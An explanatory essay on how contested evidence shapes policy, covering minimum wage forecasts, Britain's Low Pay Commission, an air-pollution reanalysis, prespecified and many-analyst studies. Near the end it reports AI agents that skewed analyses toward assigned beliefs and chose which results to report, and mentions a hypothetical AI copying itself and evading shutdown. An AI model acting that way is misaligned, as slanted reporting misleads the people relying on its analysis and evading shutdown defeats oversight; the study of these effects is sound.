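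In 2021 Scott again stressed the raises, this time for 17 million workers, and said the new forecast strengthened the case for including a $15 minimum in a pandemic relief bill, PBS reported. The Economic Policy Institute said CBO's assumptions about job losses were "just wrong", according to an article on Bernie Sanders' Senate website. CBO's forecast of job losses seemed to have risen slightly since 2019, from 1.3 million to 1.4 million, but the first figure was a median and the second an average. The average is normally larger than the median when the range of possible losses stretches much further upward than downward, so the increase doesn't show that CBO had become more pessimistic.

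These exchanges are also evidence against Friedman's claim. In 2014 a spokesman for John Boehner, the Republican Speaker of the House, accepted that a higher minimum wage would help some workers but opposed it because others would lose their jobs. In 2019 Scott said the bill would be worthwhile even if CBO's job estimates were right. Both were willing to accept the same forecast but disagreed about whether the gains justified the losses. Party politicians are not the disinterested citizens Friedman described, but in the 1996 survey of labour economists, values also explained far more of the support for a higher minimum wage than forecasts of job losses did.

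### How 18,000 jobs travelled from a working paper to the press

In July 2025 Clemens and colleagues estimated that California's $20 minimum wage for fast-food workers had eliminated about 18,000 jobs. The Cato Institute notes that opponents of minimum wages like to quote this number, while supporters prefer to say that employment fell by 2.7%. The Sling, which supports the law, called the 2.7% fall "scant" and calculated that 973 of every 1,000 workers had kept their jobs and benefited.

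The Sling then averaged the 2.7% with the results of two other studies to get a loss of under 1%. It counted both of the others as exactly zero, though one had found "modest if any" effects. The article also questioned Clemens's conservative connections and asked whether his funders benefited from the research, but didn't examine the politics or funding of the studies it preferred.

In April 2026, Rogelberg (2026) attributed the 18,000 figure to a Cato Institute report in Fortune's *Economists warned California not to raise the minimum wage to $20*, without naming Clemens or his co-authors. She also wrote that fast-food restaurants had lost the jobs relative to the rest of the labour market, but their paper had compared California's fast-food restaurants with those in other states. A reader would have taken the figure for a think tank's calculation and might have trusted it less as a result.

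The same article led with Reich's finding that the law had not reduced employment, and its headline said the economists who had warned against the increase "were wrong in almost every way so far". The 18,000 figure appeared much further down. According to Cato, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had already used an earlier Berkeley study by Reich and a co-author to say the policy was "strengthening our economy". That study covered fast-food pay, prices and jobs, which can't show whether the state's whole economy was stronger.

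### Using the AI studies to argue against new rules

Advocates have begun to use the research on AI and jobs in the same way. *The AI Jobs Panic Is Still Waiting on the Evidence*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, argues against sweeping new regulation. It cites the Yale Budget Lab, which found no meaningful link between an industry's AI exposure and its layoffs in data up to August 2025, and the Danish study that found almost no effect on pay or hours.

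The Center deserves credit for including the Stanford study, which is the hardest one to reconcile with its argument. The Center reports the 16% decline among young workers in exposed jobs and says that nobody knows whether it will last. But it leaves out the Stanford team's warning that the results don't prove AI was responsible, and offers an explanation it calls "intuitive", that AI does the simple tasks employers used to give beginners. It also says that AI-related job losses "don't show up in employment records", although the Stanford team found the decline in payroll records.

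The Center mainly argues that the uncertainty is too great for new rules. That is a reasonable argument against restricting AI, but it is weaker against a bill the Center mentions from Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley, which would give researchers more evidence by requiring large companies to report AI-related layoffs. The better objection is that the bill would collect the wrong information. The Stanford team found that employers were hiring fewer young people, not dismissing more of them, so a company could stop recruiting graduates and truthfully report no layoffs. Opponents of regulation could then cite the low numbers as proof that AI was harmless.

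AI companies' interests are less clear than a restaurant lobby's. A company that sells AI may gain if employers believe the technology can replace staff, but also if legislators believe it won't. Anthropic has a stake in what both groups believe, and the Stanford team's best evidence of AI's role relies on Anthropic's data about how people use Claude.

### Does selective quotation do much harm?

A defender of selective quotation could say that advocates are supposed to argue for one side, as they do in court, and that opponents have every reason to find the weaknesses in each other's evidence. On this view, selective quotation does little damage as long as someone neutral publishes a fair summary.

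CBO's record partly supports this reply. The 2019 report put the 1.3 million estimate and the full range on its first page, so any reporter could check McCarthy's tweet. CBO's method also limited the influence of any one disputed study. If the Seattle result had been −0.2 instead of −1.7, the median of the 11 studies would have stayed at −0.2, while a plain average would have moved from −0.55 to −0.42. There is no evidence that a misleading quotation changed any votes, and Scott, for one, said he would have supported the bill anyway.

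But a neutral summary helps only if people trust it, and advocates attacked CBO when they disliked its answer. In *Minimum Wage Hikes Bring Tradeoffs beyond Pay and Jobs*, Clemens (2024) recalls that Reich accused CBO of failing to distinguish good studies from bad ones. Clemens replies that Neumark and Shirley's review supports CBO. Each judged CBO by whether it agreed with the studies he already preferred. Reich was right that studies differ in quality, but CBO couldn't have ranked them in a way both sides would accept.

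Summaries also take time, and advocates can act before anyone has written one. Murray's staff chose when to release the good news, knowing that contrary results were about to appear. Readers of the mayor's press release that morning had no neutral report to compare it with, and the Washington team took another five years to publish its fuller account.

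## Can a standing commission set policy while researchers disagree?

The Congressional Budget Office only had to forecast the effects of a minimum wage. Britain's Low Pay Commission, a permanent body, reads the same kind of conflicting research and must recommend an hourly rate every year. Three of its nine members come from employer backgrounds, three come from employee representative backgrounds, and three, including the chair, are independent. In the commission's *2021 Report Summary of findings* (2021), the members noted that they had agreed unanimously every year since their first report in 1998.

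Britain had no national minimum wage until 1999. The Labour government elected in 1997 had promised one, and it set up the commission to advise on the level. Ministers usually accept the advice in full. They can refuse it, but the law requires them to give Parliament their reasons. They did so at the start, when the commission recommended £3.20 an hour for workers aged 18 to 20 and the government chose £3.00. In 2015 ministers raised the apprentice rate to £3.30, although the commission had recommended £2.80. Irish ministers have always approved the increase recommended by a similar commission there, according to The Irish Times' *Increase of 79c per hour to minimum wage recommended to Minister* (2026).

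The commission works to a yearly timetable. The government sent its instructions, called the remit, in March 2026. The Low Pay Commission's *LPC consultation letter 2026* (2026) invited evidence from April 1 to June 26. Members also commission outside research and visit different regions. They negotiate in October, once the official survey of hourly pay is available, and the new rates start the following April.

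### A low start, then a target

The first commissioners had no earlier British national minimum to learn from, and they worried that too high a rate would leave low-paid workers without jobs. The adult rate began at £3.60, about 46% of median hourly pay. The commission's later remit was to find rates that would help as many low-paid workers as possible without damaging their employment prospects. It raised the rate gradually and kept checking for job losses, and by 2015 the minimum had reached 52.5% of the median. In The Caterer's *LPC recommends 3% national minimum wage rise*, David Norgrove, then the chair, warned that sharp increases "would put jobs at risk".

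This cautious approach had a limit, because sixteen years of small increases had taught Britain little about the effects of larger ones. The Low Pay Commission admits in *Criteria for increasing the National Living Wage target* (2026) that an evidence-based body finds it hard to argue for ambitious increases without evidence of their effects, and that this evidence only really comes from trying them.

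In July 2015 the Chancellor, George Osborne, told the commission to raise the minimum for workers aged 25 and over to 60% of their median pay by 2020. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the government's independent forecaster, assumed an own-wage elasticity of −0.4 and predicted about 60,000 fewer jobs. Osborne gave the public that estimate in his Budget speech and argued that nearly a million new jobs would outweigh the loss.

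Before setting the next target, the Treasury asked Arindrajit Dube to review the international evidence. His November 2019 review covered 48 estimates. Their median own-wage elasticity was −0.16, or −0.04 in studies of broad groups of workers. He called the effect on employment "very muted" and thought there was room to explore a minimum wage between 60% and two-thirds of median pay. But he said the commission should have a clear mandate to change course if the policy did unexpected harm.

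Dube had been on one side of the American dispute for years, and Neumark would probably have written a less encouraging review. But the British evidence since then has been close to Dube's median. A study the commission ordered from the Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS) found a statistically insignificant elasticity of −0.17, and the commission's own analysis found a slight gain in jobs. The choice between Dube's figure and the OBR's also mattered less than the gap between them suggests. If wages rise by 10%, low-paid workers' total pay rises by 8.4% at Dube's −0.16 and by 6% at the OBR's −0.4. But it would fall by about 5% at −1.5, the figure Jha and colleagues preferred for American restaurants.

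In March 2020 Rishi Sunak, then Chancellor, set a minimum wage target of two-thirds of median pay by 2024, in the same speech that announced emergency pandemic support. The new remit included an "emergency brake", which let the commission recommend that the government review the target or its date if the economic evidence warranted it. That autumn the commission recommended a rise of only 2.2%, after 6.2% the year before, and kept the 2024 target. It could slow down because it still had three years to catch up, whereas slowing in the final year would have meant missing the target.

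### From a target to a rate

To estimate two-thirds of future median pay, the commission starts with hourly pay in the official April survey. It updates that figure to August using the growth in weekly pay, then relies on outside forecasts for the period after that. Each step can go wrong, as the figures for April 2027 show.

| | Hourly rate for workers aged 21 and over | Increase from £12.71 |
|---|---|---|
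| Two-thirds of median pay, as estimated in spring 2026 | £13.18 | 3.7% |
| Two-thirds of median pay, as estimated in October 2026 | £13.44 | 5.7% |
| Rate the commission recommended | £13.21 | 3.9% |

The estimate rose by 26p in about six months, mainly because the new survey showed faster pay growth than expected. The October figure implies median pay of £20.16, so the recommended rate is about 65.5% of the median. According to EconoTimes' *UK National Living Wage to Rise 3.9% to £13.21, Below LPC Benchmark* (2026), the commission justified its caution by citing weak demand for labour, with vacancies at their lowest since 2014 outside the pandemic. The government accepted the recommendations in full on October 28, 2026.

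The commission had less freedom two years earlier. Statisticians' changes to the pay survey had brought more high earners into the sample, which raised measured median pay. Cominetti (2026), in *It's good to be flexible*, explains that the commission's rigid remit meant it had to reflect this increase in the minimum wage for 2025. Low-paid workers got a larger rise partly because of the survey changes, and employers had to pay it just as their payroll taxes went up. The UK government's *Low Pay Commission Remit 2026* (2026) loosened the rule by making two-thirds of median pay the "key reference point" instead of a strict requirement.

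The commission said in October that it had found no robust evidence that recent increases in the adult rate had reduced employment. But it could have missed a real loss of jobs. It had acknowledged in its June paper that it had no robust statistical estimates for the years since the pandemic, because too few people answered the main employment survey.

### Caution over young workers

The government also wants workers aged 18 to 20 to receive the full adult minimum wage. Between April 2022 and April 2026 their minimum wage rose by 59%, compared with 34% for the adult rate and 24% for average weekly earnings. Over roughly the same period, the employment rate of people aged 18 to 24 fell to almost 6% below its 2019 level, while the rate for those aged 25 to 64 was only 1% below.

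Cominetti (2026), in *Is the minimum wage to blame for falling youth employment?*, shows that neither more studying nor migration explains the fall in youth employment, but he can't identify the cause with confidence. The minimum wage is one possible cause, though an IFS analysis of recent increases in the youth rate couldn't rule out an effect of zero. Another is that shops and hospitality, which provide two in five young people's jobs, have been shrinking, and higher minimum wages may be one reason why. He doubts that AI explains the decline, because it began in 2022, when few people were using chatbots.

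The commission has responded by moving more gradually. In *LPC advice to Government on 2026 minimum wage rates* (2025), the Low Pay Commission judged the evidence insufficient to say that the increases had affected young people's employment overall. But it rejected as "too risky" a move to the adult rate for 20-year-olds in 2026, which would have raised their minimum by more than 25%. It recommended an 8.5% increase for everyone aged 18 to 20 and proposed moving 20-year-olds to the adult rate in 2027.

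The business secretary, Peter Kyle, then gave the members full flexibility over the timing because of their concerns about young people's jobs (*Letter from Peter Kyle to Low Pay Commission*). In October 2026 they dropped the 2027 step and recommended the same 3.9% rise for young workers as for adults. IBTimes UK's *UK Government Plans Minimum Wage Increases But with Smaller Rises* (2026) puts the youth rate at £11.27, up 42p, while the adult rate rises by 50p, so the gap between them will grow by 8p.

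Cominetti had advised the commission to pause. He thinks nobody can say for sure whether the minimum wage is to blame, so another large rise isn't worth the risk. He estimates that staying on course for equal rates by 2029 would have meant a rise of about 10%, to roughly £11.94. Because of the pause, a young person who works 30 hours a week at the minimum and would have kept the job anyway loses about £20 a week. In PoliticsHome's *Union Boss Warns Labour Not To Ditch Equal Minimum Wage* (2026), the head of one of Britain's biggest unions warned the government against retreating from its pledge.

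### When Germany's parliament took over

Germany introduced a national minimum wage of €8.50 in 2015 and gave its own commission more formal power. Three employer and three union members vote, and the chair votes only if they can't reach a majority. Two academics advise them but have no vote. Every two years the commission decides on a new rate. It weighs protection for workers, fair competition and the risk to jobs, and uses past wage agreements between unions and employers as its guide. The government can put the rate into force or decline to, but it needs a new law to set a different one.

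In 2022 Germany's parliament passed a law raising the minimum wage from €10.45 to €12 that October, an increase of about 15%. The Social Democrats had promised the €12 minimum in the previous year's election, which they won. The commission then went back to setting the rate. Its earlier decisions had been unanimous, but in 2023 the chair and the employers outvoted the unions to set rates of €12.41 for 2024 and €12.82 for 2025.

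The Social Democrats campaigned for a €15 minimum wage in 2025, and the new coalition government described that level as achievable in 2026. By then the commission had added 60% of full-time median pay to its own guidelines. In June 2025 its members unanimously chose €13.90 for 2026 and €14.60 for 2027, a rise of almost 14% over two years but short of €15.

Germany's parliament stepped in because of the commission's original rule. A body that follows past wage agreements can keep the minimum wage in line with other pay, but it cannot decide that the minimum was too low to begin with. In Britain, Osborne settled that question by setting a target. In both countries politicians made the big change and the commission handled the smaller ones. But Osborne gave the commission five years to reach his target, and so some control over the pace, while Germany's parliament raised the rate in one step.

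South Korea's experience suggests that a commission can't be relied on to restrain a determined government. The country also has a commission of workers, employers and independent members, yet its minimum wage rose by 29% over 2018 and 2019 after a new government promised to grow the economy by raising incomes. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) concluded that the increase slowed employment growth.

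### Does the commission just follow orders?

British employers complain about this kind of political direction. The Association of Convenience Stores told the Low Pay Commission that "arbitrary or politically motivated targets" should not drive its decisions. Cominetti, who supports the commission, agrees that for a decade after 2015 it set the adult rate by following government targets instead of weighing higher pay against the risk to jobs. The commission calls the choice of target political and says the key issue is how much risk the government will accept.

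Former prime minister Rishi Sunak called for abolishing the commission and giving ministers full control of the minimum wage, according to *Starmer ally defends minimum wage quango after Rishi Sunak jab* (Norman, 2026). He regretted not being braver in overruling the commission as minimum wages outpaced productivity. Pat McFadden, the welfare secretary, replied that ministers would then face much more direct lobbying over the rate.

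Sunak has a point about accountability, since a minister who accepts every recommendation can let the commission take the blame. But he set the two-thirds target himself and already had the power to refuse the advice. Abolishing the commission would leave the political targets in place and remove the people who slowed the increases in 2020 and 2026.

### Why the British record looks good

Between 2016 and 2025, weekly pay in minimum-wage jobs held by people aged 25 and over rose by 20% after inflation, compared with 4% for the median of other jobs. Researchers have found little sign of substantial job losses. These results may be partly due to the commission, but they may also be partly due to economic conditions.

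The OBR had expected about 900,000 more people in work by 2020, and the actual increase was about 1.9 million. Its predicted loss of 60,000 jobs would have been about 3% of that growth, far too small to notice in the national totals. Anyone who lost a job also had a better chance of finding another. The commission accepts that this unexpectedly strong labour market probably helped. The strong labour market can't explain everything, because the IFS estimate doesn't rely on national totals, but it does make the years before 2020 a poor guide to what would happen in a weaker economy.

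Gradual increases probably helped too. Employers told the commission that its published path of future rates helped them plan, and some used it to price long-term contracts. But the increases weren't really reversible. The commission has never cut the adult rate in cash terms, and when it worries about jobs it can only raise the rate more slowly and let other wages catch up.

Good data is a less convincing explanation than it would have been ten years ago. The pay survey happens once a year, and the employment survey has been unreliable since the pandemic. The tax authority receives monthly payroll records from employers. It had planned to collect hours worked too, which would have shown almost immediately whether employers were cutting shifts, but it cancelled the plan in January 2025.

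Bargaining can make people less inclined to fight over the elasticity, even though it can't reveal the true value. When CBO published a forecast, each party attacked the half it disliked. In Britain, the employer and union members have endorsed the same rate, which makes it harder for either side to dismiss. Both the British Retail Consortium and the shopworkers' union Usdaw defend the arrangement. Members can agree more easily when ministers set the target, but they also agreed before they had one.

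These explanations are hard to separate because there has been only one Low Pay Commission, just as there was only one increase in New Jersey. The strong economy seems to best explain why so few people lost their jobs before 2020. Bargaining is the more likely reason the commission has lasted through Labour, coalition and Conservative governments.

### A commission for AI and work

Governments have started to create bodies to monitor AI's effects on jobs. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Workforce Research Hub in the US Department of Labor. In January 2026 the British government announced an AI and the Future of Work Unit, with business and union representatives among its advisers. Both are closer to research offices than to the Low Pay Commission, because they are part of the government and don't have to agree on a specific policy each year. International scientific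 panels on AI don't have to agree on one either.

A body modelled on the Low Pay Commission would need a specific task, because nine people couldn't settle the whole question of AI and jobs in October. It could set the size of a subsidy for employers who hire people under 25 into occupations where AI seems to be reducing recruitment. The commission could start with a small payment, check whether it led to extra hiring, and then raise, lower or end it. This would also test a remedy, which studies of AI exposure don't do.

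Choosing the members would be harder than it was for the minimum wage. Employers and unions could each take three seats again, but some of the people with the most to lose are graduates who haven't found work, few of whom belong to a union. AI companies, which have useful data and a stake in the answer, could give evidence but not vote.

The commission would also need legal access to payroll records that show workers' ages, hours and occupations, and some measure of which firms use AI. The Low Pay Commission relies on other agencies for its data, and it could only express disappointment when the tax authority dropped the plan to collect data on hours worked. Ministers would have to state how much they were willing to spend and how much unnecessary subsidy they would tolerate. If they rejected the commission's advice, they would have to give Parliament their reasons.

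A yearly decision could be frequent enough, even though new AI models appear every few months, because graduates start looking for work every summer. A commission could study the previous summer's hiring over the winter and recommend a new subsidy in the spring, before the next group leaves university.

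## Can reanalysis or jointly agreed research settle a dispute?

The Low Pay Commission recommends a wage each year without waiting for economists to agree. Other institutions have tried to reduce the disagreement. They have rechecked a contested study, set the method before anyone could see the results, given the same data to many teams, or asked opposing researchers to design a study together. How well these methods work depends on why the researchers disagree.

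### Two studies behind an air pollution rule

In 1993 Douglas Dockery and colleagues reported that people in American cities with more fine particles in the air died at a higher rate, even after allowing for smoking, weight and education. Fine particles are less than 2.5 thousandths of a millimetre across, and many come from burning fuel. The team had followed 8,111 adults in six cities for 14 to 16 years, in what became known as the Harvard Six Cities Study. In 1995 Arden Pope and colleagues found a similar pattern among 552,138 adults in 154 cities, using records from the American Cancer Society.

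The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) relied partly on these two studies when it set a new national limit on fine particles in 1997. The agency expected the rule to prevent 20,000 deaths and save $69 billion to $144 billion a year, at a cost of $6.3 billion, according to *The EPA's Fine Particulate Matter PM2.5 Standards, Lung Disease, and Mortality* (Arnett, 2010), an attack on the rule.

Critics argued that people in polluted cities might smoke more or exercise less than the researchers had allowed for. The pollution measurements also covered only one to nine years, which might not represent what people had breathed over the long term. Outsiders couldn't test these objections because the researchers had promised participants confidentiality. Industry representatives and members of Congress pressed for the data, and some people argued that anything collected with federal money should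 be public.

Harvard and the American Cancer Society responded by asking the Health Effects Institute to organise a reanalysis, in which different researchers analyse an earlier study's data again. The institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000) describes how it worked.

### How outsiders got the records

The institute typically gets half its money from the EPA and half from 28 companies that make or sell motor vehicles and engines. That made it hard for either the regulator or the industry to dismiss the institute as working for the other side.

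Its board appointed a panel of nine experts to oversee the project. The board ruled out anyone who had worked on the original studies but accepted critics, including Suresh Moolgavkar and Sverre Vedal, who had both published objections to this kind of research. An advisory board that included people from Mobil, General Motors, the EPA and the American Lung Association commented on the plans. Thirteen teams applied to do the work, and the panel chose one led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa.

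All parties signed a data agreement in March 1998. The original researchers kept ownership of their records. Krewski's team had to work in a secure computing facility, could not pass the records on without written consent, and had to return or dispose of every copy at the end. In exchange, the team got complete access and published its methods and results in full. The original researchers answered questions and published a response in the same volume, but took no part in the reanalysis. In the New Jersey dispute, by contrast, Card and Krueger had no agreement that let them see the restaurant lobby's payroll data.

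### What the reanalysis found

Auditors compared random samples of 250 questionnaires and 250 death certificates from each study with the computer files. They found that a programming error in the Six Cities Study had cut short the records of some participants, mostly in two of the cleaner cities, and lost about 1% of the total follow-up time. Programming errors in the American Cancer Society study had left out 5,421 women's deaths, almost 10% of the correct total. Correcting these errors barely changed the results.

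| | Six Cities | American Cancer Society |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in fine particles between the most and least polluted cities | 18.6 micrograms per cubic metre | 24.5 micrograms per cubic metre |
| Relative risk of death, original study | 1.26 | 1.17 |
| Relative risk of death, reanalysis | 1.28 | 1.18 |
| Reanalysis, converted to a gap of 10 micrograms | 1.14 | 1.07 |

A relative risk of 1.26 means the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted one. The last row is a simple conversion that assumes each extra microgram raises the death rate by the same percentage. On that assumption, the Six Cities figure implies about twice as much harm from the same amount of pollution, so the reanalysis confirmed two numbers that don't agree very well.

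Krewski's team then tested whether other reasonable methods changed the results. Adding factors such as physical activity and marital status made little difference. Accounting for the general decline in particle pollution substantially reduced the Six Cities estimate, but it remained statistically significant.

The link between particles and deaths weakened in two other tests. The first adjusted for the fact that neighbouring cities tend to have similar pollution and similar death rates, so 154 cities provide less independent evidence than they seem to. The second added sulphur dioxide, a gas that often comes from the same sources, and the gas's own link with deaths persisted. The team concluded that more than one pollutant might be responsible. That matters to a regulator, because a limit on particles will save fewer lives if the gas causes some of the deaths.

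The institute's reviewers warned that the adjustment for neighbouring cities might go too far. Fine particles spread across whole regions, so removing regional differences may also remove part of the particles' effect. The Stanford team had a similar problem when it adjusted for education in its study of AI and young workers.

### The objections that survived

The reanalysis clearly established whether the published numbers were right. It could not show that particles caused the deaths, and the reviewers wrote that no single study of this type could. Moolgavkar had helped oversee the project but was still objecting in 2005 and 2007, according to *Chronic Exposure to Fine Particles and Mortality* (Lepeule, 2012). He argued that the statistical model wrongly treated the effects of other risk factors as constant over time, that risk might not rise in a straight line with pollution, and that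 little data existed for pollution levels near or below the legal limit.

Arnett was still calling the links weak in 2010, but accepted the original figures of 26% and 17% higher death rates. The remaining argument is about what those figures mean, so auditing more death certificates won't resolve it. A 17% higher death rate is a small difference by the standards of smoking research, and an unmeasured factor can more easily produce a small difference than a large one. But it would mean a great many deaths if the cause is something that millions of people breathe.

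The reanalysis was also slow. Harvard asked for it in April 1997 and the institute published it in July 2000, three years after the EPA had set its limit. The institute had intended the reanalysis to inform the next review of the rule.

The confidential payroll records behind the Stanford study of AI and jobs would suit a similar project. Some AI companies already let outside evaluators work inside them, so a payroll company could presumably do the same for a few economists.

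### Fixing the method before the data arrive

A reanalysis can confirm every number in a study without showing how many other analyses the researchers tried and dropped. Neumark thought this selection might be distorting research on minimum wages, because the same economists kept getting the same kind of answer. In *The Employment Effects of Recent Minimum Wage Increases* (2001), he called these patterns "author effects". He accused no one of cheating but thought researchers, including himself, try many versions of an analysis and are more likely to notice the ones that fit what they expect. In his own earlier work, for instance, including the previous year's minimum wage had made the job losses look larger.

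The journal *Industrial Relations* invited economists involved in the dispute to try prespecification, which means fixing the data, method and tests in writing before anyone can see the results. Referees would review each design before its author analysed any data.

The federal minimum wage was due to rise in October 1996 and September 1997. Neumark learned that the government would release the October 1996 employment data at the end of May 1997, and submitted his design before then. The surveys he planned to use for 1997 and 1998 had not yet taken place. The safeguard was imperfect because he revised the design in May 1998, a year after the first data were due out, and readers have to take his word that he hadn't looked at them.

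The design included the measure of the minimum wage that Neumark preferred and one that Card had used.

| Group | Estimated effect on employment |
|---|---|
| All teenagers | Close to zero |
| Everyone aged 16 to 24 | Some elasticities around −0.15, none statistically significant |
| Aged 16 to 24, out of school, high school education or less | Losses about a year later, mostly significant in the main versions |
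| Aged 16 to 24, out of school, did not finish high school | About 3.9% fewer employed if the new minimum affected another 10% of them |

The losses appeared among less educated workers, as Neumark had predicted, which makes them more convincing than if he had found the group by searching through the results. But many of the estimates were imprecise. Between 1995 and 1996 the minimum wage rose by the same 50 cents in all but seven states, which left few places to compare. Prespecification reduced precision further because Neumark had to ignore all the older data that he and others had already seen.

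He also reported that other prominent researchers in the dispute had declined to take part. An economist who expected no job losses might have studied different workers or asked what happened to total pay. Writing down the method in advance stops researchers from choosing it after they see the results, but their beliefs can still influence their choice.

Neumark and Yen found a different pattern in a later prespecified study, *Effects of Recent Minimum Wage Policies in California and Nationwide*. They registered their plan before the release of data covering two years of city minimum wage increases. Nationally, they found some evidence of job losses among teenagers but none among young adults or people who had not finished high school, almost the reverse of the 2001 results. The difference could be due to chance or to the different places and years. Neumark can't be accused of searching for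 a result he liked in either study, but the two together still don't show which workers lose jobs.

Clemens and Strain say economists rarely write such plans except for experiments. The method would suit research on AI and jobs, where new data arrive every month. Economists who blame AI for the decline in young people's hiring and those who blame the end of the pandemic boom could each write down now what they expect to happen to 2027 graduates.

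### Many teams with the same data

In a many-analyst study, organisers give many teams the same data and question and compare their answers. Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, asked 73 teams whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. The organisers recorded every analytical decision by the teams that they could identify, but those decisions explained less than 5% of the variation in the numerical results.

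Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, replied that the teams had not all answered the same question. They could choose between two measures of immigration and six measures of support, on subjects as different as pensions and housing. Immigration could easily affect support for one and not the other. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answered that researchers often start with a loosely worded hypothesis and data that seem suitable. Both points are fair, but Engzell's means the spread shouldn't be read as 73 answers to one question.

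Huntington-Klein and Portner (2025), in *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics*, tested this by having 146 teams do the same task three times, with stricter rules each time. The teams estimated how much an American programme for immigrants who arrived as children had increased their chance of working full-time.

| Round | What the organisers fixed | Median estimate | Range of the middle half of estimates |
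|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The question and the source of the data | +3.0 points | +1.4 to +5.1 |
| 2 | Also who counted as affected and whom to compare them with | +3.2 points | +1.5 to +5.8 |
| 3 | Also a data set the organisers had already cleaned | +5.0 points | +3.1 to +5.8 |

Stricter instructions in the second round did not bring the estimates closer together, partly because some teams didn't follow them properly. All teams had the same definition of an affected person, but the counts from the middle half of teams still ranged from about 6,000 to 16,000. The estimates came closer together only when all teams used the same cleaned data, and even that narrowing was not statistically significant.

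The median estimate also rose from about 3 points to 5 in the third round. Agreement among the teams can't show whether most of them had been underestimating the effect until the organisers cleaned the data, or whether the organisers made a mistake in the cleaning that nearly every team repeated.

AI has made this kind of study cheap. For *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave stock market data to 150 AI agents and asked each to test six hypotheses. The experiment cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours, whereas a similar study with human teams took about 27 person-years. On one question, whether trading volume had grown, the middle half of the agents' estimates of annual growth spanned 10.7 percentage points. Almost all of that spread came from whether an agent measured volume in dollars or shares. Among agents that made the same choice, the spread was a quarter of a percentage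 point or less.

Written reviews by other AI agents hardly changed the spread. It shrank sharply after the agents saw the five top-rated reports, but Gao and Xiao attribute this mainly to imitation. A government that asked several AI systems for advice could mistake agreement produced by imitation for evidence.

Gao and Xiao then had agents try alternative methods on ten published papers. The agents reproduced the original estimates in all ten, but in five, the paper's own data did not support a published claim that a result was robust. Checking only the original calculations would not have revealed these unsupported claims.

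### Do researchers find what they already believe?

The organisers of the immigration study had asked participants for their views on immigration policy before showing them the data. Borjas and Breznau used the answers to compare 71 of the teams in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (2026). On average, teams that favoured immigration found that it slightly increased support for social programmes, and teams that opposed it found a slight decrease. The raw gap was small, at 0.033, but it grew to 0.085 when Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the researchers' academic disciplines and experience. Five choices of method accounted for about two thirds of the gap.

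In *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) reanalysed the data and said the result depended on a coding error. The adjustment compared teams with similar disciplinary backgrounds. Four teams had no match, so their 80 estimates, which ran against the ideology hypothesis, dropped out of the comparison. When Auspurg and Brüderl grouped the disciplines differently, the gap was no longer statistically significant. A commentary, *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, reports that they tried 84 versions and found a significant effect in only three, all close to the original.

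In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) deny that there was a coding error and say the criticism doesn't require them to change their conclusions. Whether or not there was an error, a finding that depends on how four teams are classified is weak evidence. But failing to find a significant effect in 71 teams, few of which opposed immigration, doesn't show that researchers' views have no influence.

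Researchers can randomly assign beliefs to AI agents but not to scientists. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, told some agents that immigration strengthens support for welfare and others that it weakens it. All the agents got the same data and the same instruction to be rigorous. Their results leaned towards their assigned beliefs, and the gap between the two groups was about 72% as large as the unadjusted gap among human teams. The gap remained when the researchers scrambled the data so that immigration had no real connection with welfare attitudes.

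The agents' first attempts were almost identical. The gap appeared as they tried more models and grew when each agent chose which one to report. Across this question and three others, 86% of the reports passed a review by a different AI model. Human experts reviewed a sample of 40 reports, and 31 passed with a majority of reviewers.

These results show that belief alone can push an analyst towards a conclusion without any obvious mistake. They don't show how often that happens to people, since an AI model may follow an assigned belief more closely than an economist follows their own. Each analysis cost about $1.68, so a lobby group could afford to run thousands and publish the one it liked. A reviewer who saw only that one would probably find nothing wrong.

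### When opponents design a study together

Neumark's critics did not take part in the prespecified study, so they never had to say what result would change their minds. An adversarial collaboration tries to avoid this problem by having researchers who expect opposite results design a study together, often with a neutral colleague's help.

Psychologists used jointly agreed research to narrow a disagreement about money and happiness. In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that Americans' day-to-day happiness rose with income up to about $75,000 a year and then levelled off. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth, who had used people's phones to ask how they felt at random moments, found that happiness kept rising above that level. Kahneman and Killingsworth then worked together, with Barbara Mellers as a neutral party, and published *Income and emotional well-being* in 2023.

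They went back to Killingsworth's data and looked separately at happier and less happy people. Happiness levelled off only among the least happy and continued to rise with income for everyone else. The earlier study had missed this continued rise because it used yes-or-no questions. Most people already gave the happiest possible answer, so a richer person had no way to report feeling better. Each side had been partly right, and both signed the explanation. They had not shown that higher pay makes people happier, since happier people may also earn more, but they had not been disagreeing about that.

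A collaboration on AI risk clarified why people disagreed but did little to bring their views closer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes how 22 people discussed whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 2100. The concerned group put the chance at 20%, and the sceptics, mostly people with strong forecasting records, put it at 0.12%.

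The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best they found was an independent evaluator concluding that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected that learning whether this had happened would narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point. When the question covered a wider range of severe harms over the next thousand years, the groups' estimates were much closer, at 40% and 30%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon severe harms could occur and what would happen after 2030.

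The happiness researchers already had data that could test both explanations. The forecasters were arguing about events that hadn't happened, and relied mostly on their general views of how the world changes. It was still useful to learn that their dispute had little to do with the next few years, because it means policymakers shouldn't expect early evidence to settle it.

### Matching the method to the disagreement

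| Reason for the disagreement | Reanalysis | Prespecification | Many analysts | Adversarial collaboration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the data or code | Most direct way to find it | Little help | May reveal it if teams compare their work | May reveal it if both sides see the data |
| Selective analysis | Shows whether other methods change the result | Prevents it in new studies | Shows whether a published result is unusual | Limits it, since opponents must accept the method |
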